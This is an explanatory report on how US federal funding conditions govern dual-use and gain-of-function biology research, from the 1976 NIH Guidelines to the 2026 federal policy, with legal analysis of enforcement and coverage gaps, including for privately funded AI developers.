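# Safety rules tied to research funding: what they cover in dual-use biology, and whether they can reach private AI developers

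## Dual-use research and the rules attached to its funding

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results or materials to cause serious harm. The term is used mostly in the life sciences. In the United States, much of the safety oversight of this research comes from conditions that federal agencies attach to grants, and less comes from laws that bind every laboratory. Such a condition is a funding-conditioned standard, meaning a rule that binds an institution because it accepted public money on terms that include the rule.

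Attaching safety rules to research funding is a fifty-year-old method, and federal agencies are now rewriting most of the rules that depend on it. It is less clear whether the method could also govern frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Those companies work largely with private money, and in biology the method has always been weakest where research is privately funded.

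### Accidents, misuse and gain of function

Virologists who study bird influenza may want to know which genetic changes would let a strain spread between mammals, so that public health teams can watch for those changes in wild flocks. To find out, they may have to make a strain with those changes. The list of changes would help the surveillance teams, but it would equally help anyone who wanted to start an epidemic. The strain itself would be dangerous outside the laboratory, whatever its makers intended.

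Such a project could go wrong by accident or through a deliberate act. A technician might breathe in the virus and carry it home, which would be a failure of biosafety, or an insider might pass a vial or an unpublished genetic sequence to someone who means harm, which would be a failure of biosecurity. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the 2026 federal policy for short, makes the same distinction. It uses biosafety for unintentional exposure and release, and biosecurity for theft, misuse and intentional release, including of information as well as materials. The distinction matters when writing rules because air filters and sealed cabinets can't prevent the misuse of a published recipe, and a committee that is good at choosing containment equipment may not be good at judging what a hostile reader could do with a paper.

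The influenza project is also gain-of-function research, a loose name for experiments that give an organism a new property or strengthen one it already had. Taken literally, the phrase covers a great deal of ordinary biology, including altering bacteria to produce insulin. Officials worry about a much smaller set, which the 2026 federal policy calls dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The policy defines this as work that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven harmful outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or a changed host range, and that could also seriously harm society. Work that made a microbe spread more easily would therefore fall outside the definition if the microbe could do no significant damage.

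A dual-use experiment doesn't have to start with a dangerous organism, or with any organism. Deanna Lee, host of *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American policy research institute RAND, described work in which AI models designed entirely new viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, but Lee called the result a warning sign because of the biological threats that more advanced AI might make possible.

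### A funder without the power to regulate

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's medical research agency, made up of 27 institutes and centers within the Department of Health and Human Services. According to its director, Jay Bhattacharya (2025), in *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight*, NIH pays for more biomedical research than any other public body in the world. It also runs its own laboratories. NIH is not a regulator, and it began writing safety rules largely because scientists asked it to.

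By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from two different organisms and put the resulting recombinant DNA into a living cell. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) traces the first organized alarm to a conference in July 1973, whose participants voted to send an open letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to form a study committee. The Academy did so, and in July 1974 the committee's members published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues throughout the world to put off certain experiments until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. No law required scientists to observe this moratorium. The letter also asked the director of NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and NIH set one up on 7 October 1974.

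The letter had also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. The 150 people present included 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 members of the press and four attorneys. The participants concluded that the research should go on, provided that the containment for each type of experiment matched its likely hazard. They thought some experiments were too hazardous to attempt for the time being.

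NIH took another sixteen months to turn that conclusion into rules. Its recombinant DNA committee debated three versions, and a second advisory committee, joined by consultants from law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environmental field, discussed the draft at an open meeting in February 1976. The director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They prohibited a short list of experiments, such as deliberately transferring genes for highly potent toxins, and set graded containment requirements for the rest. Physical containment ran from P1, standard laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated facility built for the purpose. Biological containment meant using hosts and DNA carriers too weak to live outside the laboratory. For the middle grade of biological containment, researchers had to show by laboratory tests that no more than one in 100 million of the DNA carriers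 would survive outside specially designed conditions.

All of this was precautionary. Nobody had shown that a recombinant organism could be hazardous, as the biochemist Maxine Singer told California's lawmakers at the outset in *Testimony/California State Legislature* (1977). She said the aim was to protect against "an unlikely, uncertain, yet unacceptable event".

NIH enforced the Guidelines through its grants. It issued them under the parts of the Public Health Service Act that concern research and investigation, which gave it no power over laboratories it did not fund. Applicants had to estimate the hazards of the proposed work and describe the containment. After NIH approved a grant, but before any experiment began, the investigator and an official of the institution signed a memorandum promising to follow the Guidelines. An investigator who broke that promise could lose the grant, but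 NIH could do little else because, in Singer's words, it "has no statutory regulatory authority".

Fredrickson and his colleagues knew that NIH's rules did not cover every scientist. They issued the Guidelines before finishing the environmental review that federal law would normally have required first, partly because they thought an escape was more likely without rules, and partly, as NIH explained, to promote acceptance among scientists "who do not come under the purview of NIH". Other public funders followed quickly, and by January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, the Department of Agriculture and others had adopted the Guidelines for the research they sponsored. Singer could point only to voluntary compliance for work funded by companies, private donors or state governments. A federal committee was then reviewing the powers of existing regulators, including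 the environmental and workplace safety agencies, but probably none of them was suited to regulating this work. She expected Congress to fill the gap, but the bills of 1977 and 1978 failed.

The gap remains much as it was when Singer testified. In the first footnote of its 2026 policy, the U.S. Government concedes that stopping DGOF research at all American entities would require legislation, and it leaves privately funded research to an interagency working group.

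### From the Guidelines to the policies of 2026

Since 2012 there have been two sets of rules, which are easy to confuse because NIH applies both to its grantees. The NIH Guidelines cover biosafety, meaning how laboratories should contain what they make. A separate series of government-wide policies on dual-use research governs whether certain experiments should receive federal money, and under what precautions. The government has rewritten the dual-use policies repeatedly.

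Federal oversight of dual use research of concern (DURC) began with a 2012 policy for funding agencies and a 2014 policy for the institutions that do the work. Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens, known as P3CO, followed in 2017. In May 2024 the White House combined these in one policy, and NIH's notice on how to apply it is dated 10 January 2025 (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*). In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement policy and suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function. The replacement came fourteen months later and moved from lists of named agents to a test based on risk.

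The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Date | Instrument | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | NIH Guidelines | Containment of recombinant DNA, now of recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids | In force |
| 2012 | DURC policy for federal agencies | Agencies' review of the dual-use research they fund | Replaced |
| 2014 | DURC policy for institutions | Institutions' review of their own dual-use research | Replaced |
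| 2017 | P3CO framework | Review of proposed work on potential pandemic pathogens | Replaced |
| May 2024 | Combined policy on DURC and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Both subjects under one set of procedures | Replaced |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspension of federally funded potential DGOF research; order for a new policy | In force |
| 20 July 2026 | 2026 federal policy | Ban on federal money for DGOF research and for some research abroad | In force, not yet fully implemented |
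| 19 August 2026 | Draft NIH biosafety policy | Biosafety rules for all research involving biohazards | Proposed; no final version known |

The 2026 federal policy is in force but may not yet be fully operating. Agencies may not fund DGOF research, but they may fund potential DGOF research once a single independent review body has examined the proposal. They had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create that body, and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. As of early December, no announcement of the review body or of NIH's guidance is known, though one may have been missed. Until both exist, the 2025 suspension continues, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grantees of 28 July, keeps all potential DGOF projects on hold. A virologist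 with a borderline project may therefore face stricter rules now than under the finished policy, because the project must stop entirely instead of going to review.

The draft NIH biosafety policy is further from taking effect. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and no final version is known as of early December. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets the effective date six months after the final text is published, so a version published in December 2026 would not apply until June 2027. Until the new policy takes effect, grantees must still follow NIH's 1976 Guidelines, as amended.

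If NIH adopts the draft, the scope of its rules will widen considerably. The present Guidelines cover research that uses a particular technique, recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids. The draft would also cover natural agents that cause human disease, toxins, and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases, according to a comparison published alongside it (NIH, 2026). Bhattacharya had given the reasons a year earlier, arguing that risks exist beyond recombinant technology and that some recombinant methods have become so common and so safe that they may no longer warrant the old level of review. The legal mechanism would stay the same. Both the Guidelines and the draft bind an institution through a term and condition of award, a requirement written into the grant or contract. A recipient that breaches it can lose its funding.

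Meanwhile, NIH has continued to add conditions. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, records guidance of 13 November 2026 that gives federally funded recipients until 13 July 2027 to start buying synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that adhere to a national screening policy. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, by contrast, every entity that possesses, uses or transfers certain listed pathogens and toxins must follow federal regulations, whoever pays for the work. The 2026 federal policy does not change that program.

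### Which activity, which institution, whose money

Whether a standard tied to research funding covers a given piece of research depends on what the activity is, which institution carries it out, and who funds it. The influenza project shows how much each factor can affect coverage.

The NIH Guidelines apply when virologists alter a strain by genetic engineering at an institution with NIH support. If the virologists let the virus change by growing it through many generations, the Guidelines don't apply, because no recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid is involved, although the resulting strain might be just as transmissible. The NIH draft would cover both methods. Coverage under the 2026 federal policy depends on the outcome, and the technique makes little difference.

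A funding rule can cover all relevant research at a funded institution or only the research that the funding pays for. A university that holds NIH grants might run the influenza project entirely on a gift from a private foundation. The draft NIH policy would extend its biosafety conditions to all research within its scope at a funded institution, "irrespective of the source of funding", so the private gift would make no difference. The ban in the 2026 federal policy applies to federally funded research. The university would still have to identify the foundation's project and report it each year to its main federal funder in the life sciences, but the U.S. Government only encourages it to have plans for stopping such work.

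Neither policy binds a company that takes on the same project and has never received federal research money. The U.S. Government "strongly encouraged" such institutions to adopt equivalent oversight and warned that failure to do so may affect their later eligibility for federal funds, but this gives a firm that does not intend to apply little reason to comply. Unless the strain is on the select agent list, the company can carry out, without conditions, work that the university could not do with a federal grant. Research falls into a coverage gap when it is as risky as what a rule covers but escapes the rule because of its funder, its location or the rule's wording.

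## How a funding condition binds a laboratory

Once an institution accepts a federal grant, it must follow the safety rules attached to the award because it agreed to them. People often call such rules voluntary because nobody has to apply for a grant. A laboratory that wants nothing from NIH, for example, can disregard the NIH Guidelines without breaking any federal law.

A large medical school can hardly refuse next year's federal awards over a new condition it dislikes, because it hired staff and built laboratories expecting that money. Courts still treat accepting the condition as a choice in most cases.

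### Statutes, codes and purchase contracts

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* distinguishes rules that apply only to work with select agents, rules that apply only to federally funded research, and nonbinding guidance. A virologist may have to deal with all three at once.

The Select Agent Regulations are based on a statute and apply regardless of who pays for the work. A company that keeps a listed virus must register with the federal government, and possessing the virus without registration can be a crime.

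A code of conduct does not bind a laboratory the way a funding condition does. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the standard American manual of laboratory containment, is advisory, as was the 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. A funder can give a code more force by including it in a funding condition. Under the draft NIH biosafety policy, if the manual gives no containment level for a new agent, the committee would have to ask NIH for one and could not approve the work until NIH had authorized it.

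Funding conditions also differ from the terms of a purchase. When the government buys vaccine doses, it can specify how the manufacturer must make them, but its terms mostly concern the doses themselves. A grant supports research for a public purpose, and the agency receives no goods in return. Its conditions can extend to work that the grant does not fund, as the NIH Guidelines do. This distinction has become less clear in practice, because the 2026 federal policy calls for the same compliance terms in grants, contracts, cooperative agreements and "Other Transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules.

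### From the agency to the laboratory bench

The 2026 U.S. federal policy directs agencies to write its requirements into their terms of funding. The requirements become legally enforceable against a university mainly through those terms.

In its notice of 28 July, NIH announced the policy to its grantees, said it expected all research institutions to comply, and promised detailed guidance. Agencies have until 16 January 2027 to put the new compliance terms into every life sciences award. Even the 2025 suspension of potential DGOF research depended on existing agreements, since NIH committed to suspending or ending projects "consistent with any relevant terms and conditions of the funding".

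An institution takes on the duty when it accepts an award. Under NIH's *Updated Terms and Conditions of Award* (2025), the recipient agrees by accepting that continued funding depends on, among other things, its compliance with the terms. According to guidance that the University of Iowa passed on to its researchers, a recipient agrees to the terms when it draws money from the federal payment system, and must ask any questions before then. NIH applied its 2025 terms to continuation awards as well as new ones, according to Harvard Medical School, so a scientist in the third year of a five-year project could receive the next instalment with conditions that the first lacked.

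NIH makes the award to the university, which then has to bind its own scientists. It can do this through employment rules, committee approvals and training. A week after NIH's notice, Clemson University's research compliance office summarized the federal policy in *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Institutions must train researchers every year and keep a record of everyone who accepts the policy. The principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, must attest in writing whether each proposal involves DGOF or potential DGOF research. A university official must then certify that the application is accurate and truthful. An agency may treat a scientist's violation as a violation by the employer, so the university has reason to check the scientist's answer before certifying the application.

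The draft NIH biosafety policy would add a written assurance, signed by an authorized official on behalf of the whole institution. The assurance would cover all research within the policy's scope, whereas the 1976 memorandum covered a single grant. NIH would have to approve the assurance before any of that research could go ahead, and approval would last up to four years.

### The clause in the NIH Guidelines

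Section I-D of the NIH Guidelines, in the April 2024 edition, requires an institution that receives NIH money for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research to ensure that all such research at the institution follows the Guidelines, whoever funds it (NIH, 2024). The same duty covers research that the institution sponsors elsewhere. The draft biosafety policy would keep this wording almost unchanged.

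The condition applies once an institution receives NIH support for recombinant research. A college whose only NIH grant paid for a telephone survey would not be bound, although under the draft policy any NIH funding would be enough. The duty falls on the institution, and an individual biologist can't take NIH money for recombinant research unless an institution accepts the responsibilities.

If a project funded by NIH breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its support for that project. If a private foundation funds the project instead, NIH has no payment to stop. Section I-D therefore allows NIH to cut off its funding for other recombinant research at the institution, or to require its prior approval for any or all recombinant projects there. Because a careless privately funded experiment could lead to the loss of a colleague's federal grant, the university has a financial reason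 to supervise research that NIH does not pay for.

Anyone may report a breach to NIH and to the institution. NIH must follow its parent department's procedures before it suspends or ends funding, so the clause does not let it stop paying because of an accusation alone.

### False certification as fraud

Under the 2026 federal policy, a grant recipient that breaks the rules risks a fraud suit as well as the loss of its grant. Agencies are to include a term in each life sciences award in which the recipient confirms that its compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions. The word comes from the False Claims Act, the main federal law against obtaining government money by deception.

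The Act makes anyone liable who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or knowingly makes a false statement material to such a claim. According to PolicyRisk, a legal reference site, a statement is material if it could influence payment. A person acts knowingly if they know the information is false, deliberately stay ignorant of the truth, or recklessly disregard it, and the government need not prove an intent to defraud.

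Suppose a virologist attests that her influenza project has no potential to become DGOF research, although her pilot data already suggest that the strain spreads more easily between mammals. The university certifies the application without asking about the data, and NIH pays. The government could argue that every later request for payment relied on a false statement. The university would probably reply that NIH would have paid anyway. The new term makes that defence much harder, because the university will already have agreed that compliance mattered to NIH's decision to pay.

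The new term does not remove the materiality defence altogether. In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government can't make a requirement material simply by labelling it a condition of payment. The label counts as evidence, but so does the government's conduct, and materiality is difficult to prove if an agency keeps paying when it knows of violations. The new term will therefore carry less weight in court if agencies tolerate false attestations.

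The government would also have to prove what the university knew. Whether research counts as potential DGOF depends on whether experts would expect a harmful outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and competent virologists will sometimes disagree about that. A scientist who reasoned carefully and turned out to be wrong has not committed fraud, but one who answered "no" without looking at her own results may have acted recklessly. In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm's analysis, Baer (2026) advises institutions to record the scientific basis of each classification. She also points out that which certifications, invoices and progress reports carry liability will depend on the wording of individual awards, much of which has yet to appear.

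A false attestation could cost a university several times the value of its grant. The statute, as published by GovInfo, sets liability at three times the government's damages plus a penalty for each violation. Since July 2025 the penalty has ranged from $14,308 to $28,619 per claim, according to the law firm Whistleblower LLC. Suppose a false attestation wins a grant of $1 million, which the university draws through 20 claims. If a court counted the whole grant as damages, the university would owe $3 million plus penalties of roughly $286,000 to $572,000. A court might well do so. In *United States ex rel. Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012), which concerned an NIH training grant at Cornell, a federal appeals court counted the whole grant because the government had not received what it paid for.

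A university would usually have more to fear from tripled damages than from per-claim penalties, because a research grant involves relatively few requests for payment. Penalties matter more in industries that submit thousands of claims. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025) describes a case in which a jury found 21,844 false claims but only about $2.8 million in damages. The whistleblower sought nearly $450 million in penalties, but the court cut the penalties below the statutory range because the Constitution prohibits excessive fines.

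The Act may also help to expose violations that officials would not find. A private person can sue in the government's name and, according to PolicyRisk, keep 25 to 30 percent of the recovery if the government does not join the case. A junior researcher who knows what the laboratory is making could bring such a suit. WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant* discusses a settlement under the Act by the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and warns other institutions about misleading statements in grant applications. That case did not concern biosafety, and it remains to be seen whether the government will sue over a mistaken or dishonest DGOF attestation.

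### What a funder may not demand

The Constitution limits what the government can require in return for its money. The leading recent case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to private organizations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some objected that the condition would make it harder to work with sex workers and restrict what they could say with private money.

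The Supreme Court struck the condition down by six votes to two. The majority held that Congress may decide which activities to fund and may stop recipients from spending the money on anything else, but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme. The pledge controlled such speech because an organization can't profess a belief for a grant and contradict it on its own time. The organizations did not challenge a separate condition that barred them from using the federal money to promote prostitution.

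Institution-wide safety rules also extend beyond the work that the government funds, but the decision is less of a threat to them because it concerned speech. A rule about how to contain a modified virus mainly governs conduct, and an earlier case gives the government more room to set conditions on conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), law schools challenged a statute that withheld federal funds from universities if any part of them denied military recruiters the access it gave to other employers. The Court upheld the statute unanimously. It reasoned that Congress could have required equal access directly without violating the First Amendment, so it could also attach the requirement to funding.

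The same reasoning probably protects Section I-D. Congress could require every laboratory to keep engineered pathogens contained, whoever paid for the research, and this would raise few free-speech objections. A university would therefore struggle to argue that it has a constitutional right to run a privately funded experiment without a safety cabinet. However, the Supreme Court has not ruled on a biosafety condition of this kind. An agency also needs authority from Congress for the conditions it attaches, and for the 2026 policy the U.S. Government relies partly on a 2023 statute on the oversight of pathogen research.

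Rules about information are more open to legal challenge. Under the 2026 policy, a project's risk-reduction plan may include telling journal publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript, and other controls on sharing information. These terms are easier to defend when the paper came out of the funded project. If an agency demanded the same control over papers from privately funded projects, the university could invoke the 2013 decision. The policy mostly avoids this problem because, for privately funded research, it requires the university to find and report dangerous projects but largely lets the university manage their results.

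State universities can also argue that a funding condition is coercive. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money for refusing to expand the programme, because the threat left them no real choice. That protection belongs to states, so a private university could not easily claim it, however much it depended on NIH money.

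Courts can also stop an agency from enforcing terms while litigation continues. Under NIH's 2025 award terms, a condition that a court has blocked does not apply to the recipients covered by the order. Such disputes are now common. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* reports that NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025 and that federal judges ordered some of those cuts reversed. UA.News' *In the US, scientist removes cash payments from HIV study*, relaying a story from *The Guardian*, describes a pending suit in which 14 plaintiffs call NIH's review and cancellation of grants censorship. These cases are about which subjects NIH will support, but their outcome could affect how freely it can change or end an award for any reason.

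### When the money is worth the conditions

A lawful funding condition may still attract no institutions, or attract some that do not intend to comply. In a simple model, an institution accepts the terms if the funding G exceeds the cost of compliance C. It then complies if the chance of detection p, multiplied by the resulting loss L, exceeds what it could save by cheating. The figures below are illustrative, and assume that an institution that cheats saves all of C and loses one year's federal funding if caught.

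| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funding offered (G) | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of compliance (C) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Funding minus compliance cost | $98 million | −$1.5 million |
| Accepts the terms? | Yes | No |
| Loss if caught (L) | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| Chance of detection needed for compliance | Above 2% | Impossible: above 400% |

The university readily accepts the condition, and even a small chance of detection deters it from attesting falsely. The federal review body may audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. If it audited that many and recognized one in ten of the false ones it audited, the chance of detection would be 2.5 percent, just above the level needed for deterrence. A five-year ban from federal funding would raise the university's loss to $500 million and lower that level to 0.4 percent.

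These results depend on the university believing that it could lose all its funding. If it expected to lose only a single $1 million grant, cheating would save it more money than it could lose, even if it were certain to be caught. Past enforcement therefore matters as much as the maximum penalty.

The company declines the grant, and a frontier AI developer offered an equally small grant on costly terms presumably would too. If the company took the money and broke the rules, losing the award would cost it a quarter of what it had saved by not complying. Under the False Claims Act, tripled damages of $1.5 million would bring the total loss to $2 million before penalties, but compliance would still be cheaper only if the company thought detection almost certain.

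The calculation somewhat overstates the grant's value, because the company has to spend the money on research and may value $0.5 million of extra research at less than that. The cost of compliance also varies. A company that already has a biosafety committee and suitable laboratories might spend almost nothing extra and would have good reason to accept. Such conditions therefore tend to attract laboratories that already meet the standard and deter those that would have to change the most.

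An agency can keep small recipients by exempting them from costly duties. NIH requires a certified research security programme only from institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support, so the university in the example would need one and the company would not. A similar exemption would be awkward in a biosafety rule, because a small laboratory can work with a dangerous virus as easily as a large laboratory can.

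Unreliable funding further weakens the incentive to comply. Companies recently could not apply for NIH's small-business awards for about nine months, and Duane Morris' *Recap* (2026) forecasts that the resulting backlog will delay awards well into 2027. NIH can also end an award that no longer serves its priorities, to the extent the law allows, even if the recipient has done nothing wrong. An institution that may lose its funding even if it complies has less to lose by breaking the rules. If the university saw a one-in-four chance of losing its $100 million anyway, the expected loss from being caught would fall to $75 million, and the chance of detection needed to keep it compliant would rise from 2 percent to about 2.7 percent.

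## Which experiments the rules cover

An institution that accepts a grant with a safety condition must work out which of its experiments the condition covers. Federal officials have drafted such rules in four ways since 1976. They have named a laboratory technique, listed dangerous agents, asked whether a pathogen might cause a pandemic and, since July 2026, asked what harm could follow from an experiment. A rule that names a technique or an agent is easy to apply but misses dangers its drafters didn't foresee. A rule about consequences can cover those dangers, but only if somebody predicts them before the experiment begins.

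### From technique to biohazard

The NIH Guidelines apply to recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids. Synthetic nucleic acids are made by chemical synthesis or by copying, and they include chemically altered molecules that can still pair with natural DNA or RNA. A biologist nearly always knows whether her experiment will use either kind, so she can tell whether the Guidelines apply without predicting the result.

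The Guidelines require more review for more hazardous experiments. The April 2024 edition sorts the experiments it covers into six tiers. The institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which examines and approves experiments at the research institution, does most of the reviewing.

| Tier | Typical experiment | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, where this could make a disease harder to control | The NIH director and the IBC approve |
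| III-B | Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins | NIH and the IBC approve |
| III-C | Transferring engineered genetic material into human participants | The IBC approves |
| III-D | Engineering microbes that cause human disease | The IBC approves |
| III-E | Assembling no more than two-thirds of the genome of an animal or plant virus | The scientist notifies the IBC on starting |
| III-F | Handling DNA that is not in any cell, organism or virus | Nothing; the work is exempt |

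The tiers grade risk sensibly, but only for experiments that use the named technique. A laboratory can grow unmodified tuberculosis bacteria without coming under the Guidelines, while a plant scientist who puts a drought-tolerance gene into tomatoes may have to notify the IBC or wait for its approval.

The draft NIH biosafety policy would reverse both results, covering the tuberculosis laboratory and excluding the tomatoes, because it defines its scope by hazard instead of technique. NIH proposes to cover laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves any of four kinds of material: wild-type (naturally occurring) bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites that cause human disease; genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms other than plants; toxins, prions and similar proteins; and cells or organisms that contain any of these.

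Under the draft, genetic modification would include passaging, which means growing a microbe through many generations so that it adapts. It would also include reassortment, in which related viruses swap whole segments of their genomes, and stable changes that scientists make with chemicals or radiation.

By dropping plants, the draft would also leave out plant pathogens that do not cause human disease, according to NIH. A scientist could then engineer a wheat fungus to spread faster without having to follow NIH's biosafety rules. The 2026 federal policy might still cover the project, because it counts damage to agriculture as a harm.

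NIH would let institutions review low-risk work more lightly to keep the wider scope manageable. The draft uses Risk Groups, a four-step scale that ranks agents by how badly they harm people, how easily they spread and whether treatments exist. Unmodified Risk Group 1 agents, which do not normally make healthy adults ill, would stay outside the policy. One member or a subgroup of the IBC could approve work with unmodified Risk Group 2 agents, such as common *Salmonella* strains. The current Guidelines do not allow this kind of delegated review. The full committee would review work with Risk Group 3 and 4 agents and most genetic modification.

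Scientists would have to ask NIH about emerging, novel and animal-borne agents that have no recommended containment level. NIH's definition of a novel agent mentions organisms that scientists generate with synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Under the draft, an agent does not fall into Group 1 just because it is missing from the lists for Groups 2 to 4. The draft therefore keeps its lists but still covers unlisted agents, since a scientist working with one must assess its risk and may have to ask NIH.

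### The bird flu experiments and the list of 15

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ferrets catch and transmit influenza much as people do, so the results suggested that a few genetic changes might let the virus spread more easily between people.

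Fouchier's team engineered several mutations into the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it travelled through the air. Kawaoka's team put a mutated H5 gene into the virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic. Supporters and critics disagreed over whether the benefit to surveillance justified making such strains and publishing the mutations. Researchers working on the virus voluntarily halted their experiments until January 2013, according to Yandell's news report for *The Scientist*, *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

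The government issued its first DURC policy in March 2012, while that argument was still going on. Officials had to apply three tests to each project: whether it used any of 15 listed agents and toxins, whether it could produce any of seven listed experimental effects, and whether someone could directly misapply the results to cause serious and widespread harm. The list of agents, which the 2014 policy for institutions also used, included highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola virus, smallpox, plague and anthrax. The ferret experiments would have met the first test because they used bird flu, and the second because they made the virus more transmissible in a new host.

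Most scientists did not work with any of the 15 listed pathogens, so they could stop at the first question. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that the government had checked a few hundred projects on the listed pathogens and found that only a handful met the criteria for special attention.

But the 15 agents did not include any coronaviruses. A scientist could have made a bat coronavirus more infectious to human cells without coming under the DURC policies, even though one of the seven effects described that kind of change. The White House rewrote the rules in 2024 partly in response to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan, China, that had manipulated bat viruses, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a repost of a *Science* report.

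### Pathogens that might cause a pandemic

The P3CO framework of 2017 covered proposed work that officials could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, whether or not the pathogen was on a list of agents. Such a pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent. It also had to result from enhancing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence, so a natural virus did not qualify, however dangerous it was.

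Covid-19 exposed a flaw in the requirement of high virulence. The disease kills a small share of the people it infects, but it infected so many that the death toll was enormous. Zimmer and Mueller (2022), in *The New York Times*, reported that federal advisers had proposed extending review to pathogens without a high fatality rate. The advisers were also discussing software that could be used to find ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

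The 2024 policy adopted the first idea, and required only that a pathogen would probably spread widely and cause moderate to severe disease. It also kept a separate category for DURC, with a much longer list of agents. ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024), quoting *The New York Times*, reported that the policy replaced a short list of pathogens with "broad categories into which more pathogens might fall". The policy also addressed threats to crops and livestock. COGR, an association of research institutions, expected that institutions would have to evaluate substantially more protocols. The rules were due to take effect in May 2025, the same month President Trump ordered their replacement.

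A test of pandemic potential matches the danger more closely than a list of agents, but it is harder to apply. The scientist has to judge how a virus that doesn't yet exist would behave in a human population, usually from experiments on cells or animals. Showing that a strain spreads between ferrets, for example, doesn't establish that it would cause a pandemic.

### Seven outcomes and a threshold of harm

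The 2026 U.S. federal policy covers any biological agent that can harm a living thing, rather than only agents on a list. Its definition of an agent comes from criminal law and is broad enough to include a microbe that spoils food or damages equipment.

The seven outcomes that define DGOF research largely match the experimental effects listed in the 2012 policy. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of them to the Fink Report, a 2004 report on biological research. The government has kept the old description of a dangerous experiment but removed the list that limited which agents it applied to. The table illustrates how ordinary studies can come close to each outcome.

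| Outcome in the 2026 policy | A study that could come close to it |
|---|---|
| Enhancing the agent's harmful consequences | Deleting a gene to see whether it restrains a bacterium's virulence |
| Disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine | Finding which mutations let a virus escape vaccine antibodies |
| Conferring resistance to treatment, or helping the agent evade detection | Exposing tuberculosis bacteria to an antibiotic to see how resistance arises |
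| Increasing stability, transmissibility or ability to spread | Selecting influenza variants that survive longer in air |
| Altering the host range, or the tissues the agent infects | Adapting a human virus to mice so that researchers can test drugs |
| Making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible | Breeding mice with the human receptor for a virus |
| Generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent | Rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus |

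The seven outcomes in the table would cover much of microbiology if they were the whole test. The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines as substantial harm to one or more critical areas or systems, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The harm could be a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses in an important farm commodity. Lesser damage to several sectors can also add up to a significant consequence.

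Breeding susceptible mice would rarely meet this threshold. Work that made a cattle virus spread more easily might well meet it, even if the virus could not infect people. The 2017 framework would not have covered that work, because the virus could not cause a human pandemic.

Agencies may not fund DGOF research, which "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes, but after independent review they may fund potential DGOF research, which "could potentially result in" one of them. The two definitions differ by only a few words and use the same threshold of societal harm.

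If a project neither aims to produce an outcome nor has already produced it, its category depends only on how likely that outcome is. Suppose virologists propose three influenza experiments, none intended to increase transmissibility. Experts put the chance of an increase at one in 100,000 for the first, one in 20 for the second and one in two for the third. The first would probably fall outside both categories, the second would need review, and an agency could not fund the third. But the policy gives no figures, so a reviewer who considered one in 20 a substantial risk could treat the second experiment as prohibited.

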